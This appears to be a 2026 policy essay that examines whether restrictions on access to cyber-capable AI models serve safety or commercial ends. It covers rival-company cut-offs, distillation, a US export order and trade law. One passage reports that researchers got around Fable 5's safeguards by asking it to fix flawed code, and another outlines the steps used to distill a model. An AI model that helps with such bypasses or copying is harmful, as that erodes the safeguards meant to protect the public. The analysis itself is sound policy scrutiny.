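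Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their 5 December *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

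Because the findings are secret, outsiders can't measure the danger here, but they can compare the possible restrictions. Keeping the details of a weakness private while people repair the affected systems addresses the same danger as pausing the research, and is less restrictive. A pause would also delay the people designing replacements, who need to know which methods are weak.

Goldwasser objects that a pause by two American companies gains little time if other laboratories will soon find the same weaknesses. Someone defending the NSA could answer that open models are months behind and that even a few months help. But organisations take years to replace the encryption in their systems, so a delay of six or seven months would help only those already replacing it.

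The NSA breaks foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it has a stronger reason than most gatekeepers to want to be the only one that knows about a weakness. Its later conduct will be better evidence of its motive than the request. An agency concerned with protection would make sure that the people responsible for the affected systems learned of the weaknesses in time to repair them, while one that wanted the advantage would keep them secret for as long as it could.

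### Replies to the availability test

Defenders of a restriction can say that a capability available to experts isn't available to everyone. Fort's small models helped a specialist who already knew which piece of code to examine, and AISLE spent about a year building and running its system. GLM-5.3 is easier to use, but it has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it needs expensive hardware. Criminals can rent that hardware, though.

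Ease and cost matter too, because more people can carry out attacks that are easier and cheaper. In October, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A skilled person could have done the same work before, but far fewer attackers could have paid for it.

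This was a good defence of restricting Mythos Preview in April, but open models have since weakened it. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that criminals who run such models privately could manage teams of hacking agents. No developer would be watching them, so attackers may prefer a weaker open model to a stronger one whose developer keeps records.

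Blanco reported that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This may mean the danger was smaller than Anthropic claimed, but it is weak evidence, because when people run a model privately, its developer has no logs from which to trace an attack.

Finally, a useless restriction may be an honest mistake. When Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April, outsiders hadn't yet been able to try the flaws it showcased on small models, so it can't be blamed for not citing such a test. Anthropic had notice of Fort's test within two days, but that test had obvious weaknesses, and a careful company could reasonably have waited for a better one. By October the evidence was stronger and came partly from Anthropic's own staff. If a restriction outlives its reason by a few weeks,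 that is little evidence of motive. One that continues for half a year, after the gatekeeper has acknowledged that an equally capable model is free to download, is much more like the restrictions on low-risk models in the earlier example, which tripled the estimated chance that a gatekeeper sought control.

### A trial that would settle it

A better-designed trial could resolve most of the dispute over Fort's test. Researchers could recruit 200 people, half of them security professionals and half with only general computing skills, and assign 25 from each group at random to each of four conditions:

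- no AI
- the best public closed model, with its safeguards on
- the best open-weight model
- the restricted model, with its safeguards off

Everyone would get the same time and money, which would address Epoch AI's problem of telling a better model from a bigger budget. They would search whole programs, some with unpublished flaws and some with none, without being told where to look. The researchers would count the real flaws found, the false alarms, and the successful attacks on a test network monitored by a security team.

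The marginal risk for each group would be the difference between its success rate with the restricted model and its rate with the best of the other three. If people with general skills completed 2 attacks in 100 attempts with the open-weight model and 20 with the restricted one, the restriction would be keeping a dangerous tool from many people. If they completed 18 and 20, it would be doing very little to reduce the risk. A large difference only for professionals would support restricting the model because of the threat from skilled groups, but not because of the threat from amateurs.

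AISI already tests both open and closed models, so it could run such a trial if the developer supplied the restricted model. It could repeat the trial whenever a much stronger open-weight model appeared. The trial would measure what attackers gain but not how many defenders would use the model if they had access. To learn that, the researchers could offer access to a random half of the hospitals and utilities the developer had refused, and count the serious flaws each half had repaired six months later.

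## How rival AI companies are treated

If a gatekeeper bases access on risk, it should give a rival the same access as any other customer who could do the same harm. The issue comes up often because AI companies use one another's models, for example to write code or to compare with their own. Since 2025, several AI companies have lost access to a competitor's models, for reasons ranging from national security to business.

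### Who lost access

Windsurf makes a coding tool that offers AI models from several developers. In June 2025, soon after reports that OpenAI would buy the company for $3 billion, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models with less than a week's notice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also cited a shortage of computing capacity, though Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for what it used.

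Programmers could still use Claude inside Windsurf if they paid Anthropic directly and connected their own accounts. Because they could send the same requests to some of the same models, the cut-off can't have done much to prevent misuse, and Kaplan didn't claim that it had.

Two months later, on 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, citing a breach of its terms. It had learned that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the run-up to GPT-5. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI described its use as industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing, and how they handled requests about child abuse material, self-harm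 and defamation.

The last kind of comparison is safety testing, which few organisations can do better than a rival laboratory. Anthropic said it would still allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. If OpenAI did not, Anthropic was giving up outside scrutiny that a safety-minded company would want. OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

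In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in the coding tool Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a memo in which xAI's co-founder Tony Wu passed on Cursor's explanation, "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". Anthropic had stronger grounds for cutting off xAI in particular. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, The Information reported that xAI had trained its coding models on Claude's answers for months, and that its engineers carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary after the cut-off. But a policy for all major competitors would have shut out xAI even if it had done nothing wrong.

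The same month, Anthropic blocked OpenCode and similar tools, which had imitated Claude Code so that subscribers could run heavy automated jobs at a flat price. An Anthropic engineer said the reason was bugs that the company couldn't diagnose. Users suspected it was cost, since a $200 subscription could buy more than $1,000 of use at the ordinary rate.

SpaceX, which had absorbed the rival AI company xAI in February, bought Cursor for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones, including Astra, before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated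 OpenAI's terms. It added that as capabilities advanced it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra.

OpenAI then let the November date pass. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and expands access to Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, 2026). The deal includes stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026).

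If OpenAI was worried about misuse, effective protections would be a good reason to relent, but a company that had made the threat to get better terms would have relented too. If OpenAI published the protections, outsiders could judge whether they would stop SpaceX from training on the outputs, and so begin to tell the two motives apart. Analysts at IDC (2026) saw the original withdrawal as commercial in effect because it removed a leading alternative to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

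### Copying a model through its answers

What xAI reportedly did is distillation, the kind of copying that Fable 5's classifiers screen for. The copier goes through three steps:

1. It writes, or generates automatically, a very large number of prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as coding.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
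3. It trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts, and train on the grades.

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1%.

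Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A single prompt usually looked harmless, so Anthropic identified the activity by its pattern of tens of thousands of variations on one request, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

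Anthropic's stated objection was mainly about security. It warned about the loss of safeguards and said a foreign laboratory could pass a copied model to an army or a surveillance agency. It also complained that competitors got powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost. Both concerns support the same restriction, so readers can't tell from the restriction which mattered more.

xAI offers a partial comparison. If lost safeguards were the main worry, an American company's copy should have caused some of the same alarm. Anthropic cut xAI off in January but, from May, rented computing capacity from its parent, SpaceX. There are innocent explanations. Anthropic may not have known by then how much xAI had copied, and an American company was less likely to hand the result to a hostile army. Musk said in court that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train its own and that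 this was standard in the industry. Fortune (2026) also questioned where the line with standard practice lies when it covered Anthropic's accusations.

### Terms against building a competitor

Large developers' contracts restrict customers from using their AI services to develop competing products or models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bars customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement barred customers from using outputs to develop AI models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services", with an exception for permitted uses. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* likewise prohibited developing "models that compete with the Services".

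In *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic defends its limits on training models with Claude's answers on both safety and competitive grounds. It warns that the resulting models would lack its safety measures and that it couldn't see how people used those models. It also objects to customers using "our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors to our service". Customers may train a tool that sorts reviews by sentiment or summarises documents, but not a general-purpose chatbot.

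Under Ely's test of fit, a rule written purely for safety would depend on what the new model could do and how well its owner controlled it, whereas these rules depend on whether it competes. The two criteria often give the same result, because a general-purpose chatbot is more likely than a tool that sorts reviews to be both a competitor and a danger. But Anthropic would still forbid a chatbot with excellent safeguards unless the company gave written permission.

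Anthropic's ban on competing *products* is even harder to explain by safety when the product contains no copied model. Someone who uses Claude to write an ordinary code editor, for example, doesn't copy any of Claude's abilities. OpenAI and Google restricted only models in the clauses quoted above. The heading of Anthropic's clause, "Trust and Safety; Restrictions", is no evidence of a safety purpose, because Anthropic's contract provides that headings don't affect the meaning of its terms.

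Anthropic's ban on training competing models without written permission gives it a quick way to act against a rival. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before ending a contract, but it can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the ban. To show that the ban is about safety, Anthropic could publish who has received permission and which safeguards it required.

### Why a frank commercial reason is different

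Sorting the cases by the reason each supplier gave also shows what an outsider would need to check:

| Reason given | Cases | What an outsider would check |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Chinese laboratories, February 2026 | Whether other copiers who drop the safeguards get the same response |
| Breach of terms, or fear of one | OpenAI, August 2025; Cursor, August 2026 | Whether customers that don't compete lose access for similar conduct |
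| Commercial conflict | Windsurf, June 2025; xAI, January 2026, by Cursor's account | Whether access returns when the conflict ends |
| Scarce capacity | Windsurf, as a second reason | Whether similar customers lost capacity at the same time |
| Technical faults | OpenCode, January 2026 | Whether Anthropic also blocks faulty tools that cost it nothing |

Kaplan's frank explanation was useful to the people affected. Windsurf knew from it that better security wouldn't restore its access to Claude, and anyone could predict that the restriction would last about as long as OpenAI's interest in buying Windsurf. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Windsurf restored direct access for its paying users within weeks.

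If Anthropic had instead said that Windsurf was unsafe, Windsurf might have spent months fixing faults unrelated to the decision to restrict its access, while its customers abandoned a sound product. Officials would have been slower to question the decision, since they tend to defer to a developer's safety warnings but have little reason to defer to its commercial interests. The false warning would also have made later, true warnings easier to dismiss.

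A restriction can do harm even when the company is frank about its reasons. Kaplan's explanation answers much of the question of motive, but not whether Anthropic treated Windsurf's users fairly, and it may also be incomplete. Anthropic really was short of capacity. Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen "something more like 80x", as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported. But a shortage only forces a company to turn somebody away, and the company still chooses whom.

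None of these cases clearly shows a company using a safety reason to hide a commercial one. The Cursor case comes closest, because OpenAI cited Astra's growing capabilities while cutting off a company that competed with Codex. But OpenAI's main complaint was about broken contracts, and Musk had admitted one violation in court.

### Rivals inside Project Glasswing

The launch partners that Anthropic named in April 2026 included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all develop their own AI models. Google's Gemini competes directly with Claude, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot competes with Claude Code. Anthropic therefore gave some competitors access to Mythos Preview, which a company trying to be its only user would not have done.

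These companies would have been hard to leave out, though, because they make software that needed repair or resell Claude, and Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing infrastructure. Their inclusion is therefore little evidence of how Anthropic treats a rival it doesn't depend on.

OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not on the published list. Meta's absence is the most interesting because billions of people use WhatsApp and Facebook, so it had a good claim to be a maker of critical software. But Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that it didn't name in the announcement, and it invited other AI companies to help set standards. The list alone doesn't show whether Anthropic refused Meta, never asked it, or included it without saying so.

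### The law on refusing to supply a rival

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The best-known exception is the Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing* decision of 1985. A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner tickets even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because the evidence suggested it had given up short-term profit to hurt a smaller rival. In *Trinko* (2004), a case about Verizon's service to competitors on its telephone network, the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer edge of antitrust liability.

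The Aspen exception probably doesn't cover Windsurf, although the cases are similar in that Anthropic had been supplying Windsurf and Windsurf offered to keep paying. A developer short of capacity loses little by dropping one customer, because it can sell the same capacity to another. The exception also requires monopoly power, which Anthropic probably lacks.

European law is somewhat stricter with dominant companies. In *Bronner* (1998), a small newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, and the European Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if, among other things, the service is indispensable. Cursor's chief executive, quoted in State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), said OpenAI's models made up roughly 5% of Cursor's traffic, so Cursor could hardly have called them indispensable.

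In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the same court relaxed that condition for platforms that a dominant company has opened to outside developers. The company may still refuse access that would endanger the platform's security. A model sold for use in other firms' products closely resembles such a platform. If a court found the model's developer dominant, the developer would probably need evidence for a security reason, which Hilti failed to provide for its nails.

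### Comparing rivals with similar customers

When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in 2025, the coding tool Windsurf said it got no direct access, while three other coding tools, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin, seemed to have it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar. Programmers use all four for much the same things, so danger is a poor explanation for the difference. Rivalry doesn't fully explain it either, because Copilot belongs to Microsoft, which is itself a rival of Anthropic.

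Anthropic later treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. Hours after OpenAI announced its withdrawal from Cursor in August 2026, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Cursor's new owner sold a competing model, as Windsurf's expected buyer had, and part of that owner had reportedly copied Claude. On risk alone, Anthropic had more reason to drop Cursor than it ever had to drop Windsurf.

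State of AI suggested that Claude stayed in Cursor for two commercial reasons: it was the most used family of models there, and Anthropic was renting capacity from Cursor's owner. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* described Cursor as one of Anthropic's biggest customers. Anthropic gave no reason, but the contrast suggests that its treatment of rivals depends heavily on their commercial value to it.

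A cleaner comparison would use two customers that differ only in whether their owner competes with the supplier. Suppose two coding tools are similar in size, have equally good security and no record of broken contracts, and get every new model on its release day. In the same month, an AI developer buys one and a bank buys the other. The bank's tool then waits 5 days for the next model, while the AI developer's tool waits 40. The 5 days reflect caution about any new owner, which was part of OpenAI's stated concern with Cursor. The supplier would have to explain the other 35 days by naming a risk that an AI developer poses and a bank doesn't.

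Distillation is the obvious explanation, since a bank has little use for a rival chatbot. The supplier could test this by offering the makers of both tools the same controls, such as limits on volume, inspection of usage records and a ban on storing outputs for training. If the AI developer accepted them and still waited 40 days, distillation would no longer be a convincing reason for the delay. The same comparison would work for the most restricted models. OpenAI's security staff defend networks, as a bank's do, and could apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access with the same evidence.

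## How foreign countries and governments are treated

Some gatekeepers also treat otherwise similar customers differently depending on their country. A hospital in Toronto and one in Chicago that run the same software need the same repairs, so a gatekeeper that considered only risk would normally treat them alike. In some cases a company has chosen not to serve a country, and in others a government has ordered a company to stop serving one against its wishes.

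### Countries that companies choose not to serve

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in certain countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended this ban to organisations anywhere in the world that companies from those countries control (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It counts direct or indirect ownership of more than 50% as control.

Suppose a Chinese company owns 70% of a holding company, which owns 70% of a software firm in Singapore. The Chinese company's indirect stake in the firm is 49% (70% of 70%), just below the rule's threshold. But it can choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the firm's, so it controls the firm, which the rule therefore still excludes. An outsider could work this out from company registers, which makes the rule much more predictable than one that admits "trusted partners".

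Anthropic's main reason for excluding Chinese-owned companies was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. If that is the danger, checking ownership makes sense. But Anthropic also objected that these companies could copy its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. That reason is partly commercial, and it would justify excluding a company that the intelligence services had never contacted. The rule also covers every Claude model, so it is as strict with a Chinese-owned hotel in Lisbon that wants help answering guests' emails as it is with a weapons maker.

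Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which described the ban as the first of its kind by a major American AI firm. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei included turning away Chinese-controlled firms among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a draft AI bill. The lost revenue alone is weak evidence of a safety motive, because a company that mainly wanted to slow down Chinese competitors would have given up the same sales.

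OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it offers access to its models through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, but not a list of the countries it excludes. It may block an account that offers access anywhere else, according to its *Supported Countries and Territories*. The list includes Afghanistan but not Belarus. A judgment about hostile governments would hardly explain that difference, though American export controls on Belarus might.

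In July 2026 OpenAI also tightened its restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions" for its cyber tools, without naming any countries (Mitchell 2026, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*). At the same time it told individual members of its trusted access programme to register a physical security key by 1 September or return to ordinary access. A security researcher in Serbia could meet the key requirement by buying one, but would have to guess whether the tightened restrictions applied to them.

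### The June 2026 order

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the US government and received approval before releasing it on 9 June, a person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't comply. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so.

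The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique was mostly to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a bypass to reach the hacking abilities that Fable 5's filters are meant to block.

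Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It wrote in its statement that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight could reproduce the one exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have done the same work with a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

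The government then loosened the order in stages, and foreign organisations came last:

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of vetted partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 US institutions, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| 1 July | Those US institutions, while other partners waited for approval | The public, worldwide |

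Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

### A new use of export law

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it privately notify a company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence because the goods might reach military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Just Security noted that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

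Using export controls against an AI model raised two legal problems. The first was that Lutnick used a rule about certain countries to exclude everyone who wasn't American. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) accepted that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for extending such a rule to all foreigners.

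The second is whether answering a question counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if the company handed over no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

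Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, this applies when the company "releases" the technology, and a Fable user sees only answers, never the model's weights. The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy a model without its weights. The essay counters that the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from that version.

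On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. But a doubtful legal basis is only weak evidence of a bad motive, because an official who had just heard that hostile spies might get a hacking tool would also use whichever power was most readily available.

### Whether the order followed the danger

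The order's restrictions did not depend on how much risk a user posed or whether the user's country was an ally. It treated a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian intelligence service, and it barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have been needed to repair the safeguards. An American working for a foreign government could still have used the models if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

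It also did not cover other models with similar capabilities. Lutnick named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including any abroad, could therefore keep it, although it too could build attacks. Those partners had been vetted, which partly explains the difference, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on general sale, and Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

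The exemption of 26 June made access depend on employer instead of nationality. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a French one. There is a security argument for this, since an American employer is easier to investigate and sue. But the exemption also gave American firms the model before their foreign competitors, just as Alder, the invented security firm, got its model before Birch.

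Nobody outside the government had a chance to respond before the order took effect. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had judged every model by the same standard, shown Anthropic the evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem. Reuters reported that more than 80 security executives and experts had already asked for the order to be lifted. Their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

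In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," but didn't confirm or deny that the call took place. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for assessing models.

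Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI either reached this opinion after 12 June or disagreed with the decision. Publishing its assessment, with the technique removed, would show which is true. RUSI pointed out that the EU's AI Office, by contrast, has published powers to demand information and test models.

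### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Four months after the designation, the Commerce Department used its emerging-technology power against Anthropic. An export expert told Reuters that it was the first time the department had used that power. People asked whether Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department had contributed to the decision, and allies of the administration denied it.

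The comparison with OpenAI partly supports the suspicion. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release, but ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 after its release. However, OpenAI had shown them the model in advance, and a request makes more sense when nobody is using the product yet. Anthropic also had the most capable hacking model on the market, so officials worried only about danger would also have started with Anthropic.

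Someone trying to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to lift the order after 18 days because of one new classifier, so lifting it that soon is evidence against revenge. The designation still matters because officials in the same administration had already used a security label against the company, and a court had found they had no right to. That history is a reason to ask for more evidence about the order's motive than in a first dispute, but it doesn't show what the motive was.

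### Two allied testing agencies

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait much longer for access to Mythos than the order lasted. Anthropic invited it to use the model after a meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up secure arrangements, so ENISA could not yet use Mythos when the order came two weeks later. ENISA and Anthropic still held a meeting planned before the order, but they now also had to deal with American export rules, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported.

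ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, after a wait of more than three months. The June order accounts for at most 18 days of that wait. The EU's own preparations, Anthropic's caution and the American government's say over foreign partners could each explain the rest. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This suggests that Washington wasn't refusing ENISA every strong model, though the agency may also have had its secure arrangements ready by then.

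The British case shows the US government's role more clearly. AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June release. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

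A senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The second was that the developers were "American companies", and the official added that the administration had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The first is a safety reason, but it is a weak one for delaying a testing agency's access. AISI's work is to find dangers that the American testers might miss, not to defend American networks or compete with them. It could have tested the models at the same time without delaying American repairs.

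The second is a claim about who owns the technology, and it would apply equally to harmless and dangerous models. It also doesn't match the record very well, since AISI worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, when the Americans were testing it too. If the policy existed in June, officials weren't enforcing it strictly.

In October the administration reversed the request, The Telegraph reported, and American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing Washington (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Nobody reported that AISI had improved its security or that the models had become safer. A restriction that ends because a friendly minister lobbied against it was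 probably not protecting much, and a country without such a minister might have waited longer.

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the June shutdown as a "kill switch" that had become real. It compared the shutdown with Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order.

### What trade law lets governments call security

International trade rules require far less of a government that invokes security than of one that invokes health. Under the main treaty on trade in goods, a WTO member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The treaty on services, which would more naturally cover the remote use of a model, has a nearly identical clause. A government relying on either clause doesn't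 need the risk assessment or the consistent treatment that Australia needed for its salmon rules.

For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review such a claim. A WTO panel first ruled on this in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking or diverting Ukrainian goods on their way across Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia answered that its security was its own business. The United States, which wasn't a party to the dispute, also argued that panels couldn't review the claim. The panel rejected this and divided the question into parts:

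- *The emergency.* The panel decides for itself whether one exists. It can be an armed conflict, open or latent, a period of heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country.
- *The interests.* The government defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. The further the emergency is from war, the more precisely it has to explain them.
- *The measure.* The government judges what is necessary. The panel asks only whether it is plausible that the measure protects those interests.

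Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and its restrictions on transit could plausibly protect its security. World Trade Organization panels can still reject claims that abuse the security exception. In December 2022, they rejected the American claim that the exception covered its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had not had enough judges to hear a case since 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

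The June order would probably pass this test. Relations between the United States and Russia were tense enough, and barring Canadians could plausibly protect American security because a Russian agent can open an account in Canada. Nearly every security restriction on a frontier model would pass for similar reasons, so passing is very weak evidence of a government's motive.

### The case for putting one's own country first

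The Canadian account is also the best defence of the order's wide reach. If Lutnick had barred only users in China and Russia, their intelligence services could have used a front company in an allied country, as the Chinese laboratories that copied Claude used resellers. Officials couldn't know on 12 June whether the Amazon technique was a minor bypass or the beginning of a general one. A wrongly imposed ban could be lifted in weeks, as this one was, but the theft of a cyberweapon couldn't be undone. Explaining the weakness in public would have shown attackers where to look, and consulting other governments would have taken time.

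A government also has a duty to protect its own citizens first. Helping American defenders first benefits other countries as well, because hospitals and banks around the world run software that American companies repair.

This is a good defence of the first few days. It explains why Lutnick ignored borders, but not why he gave Anthropic so little evidence, even though the company already had the model and was the only one that could repair its safeguards. It also doesn't explain why foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the controls ended. American export rules already group countries and relax some licence requirements for close allies. Officials could have exempted named agencies such as AISI and ENISA in the second letter, as they exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

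In July, Kessler suggested that the June order had another purpose. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary framework, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Officials were content for the order to serve as a warning, though his answer doesn't prove they issued it as one. A government that can get what it wants with such a warning will seldom need to issue a second order, so outsiders will see only companies that appear to choose freely to serve Americans first.

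## What a developer uses itself and what it lets others use

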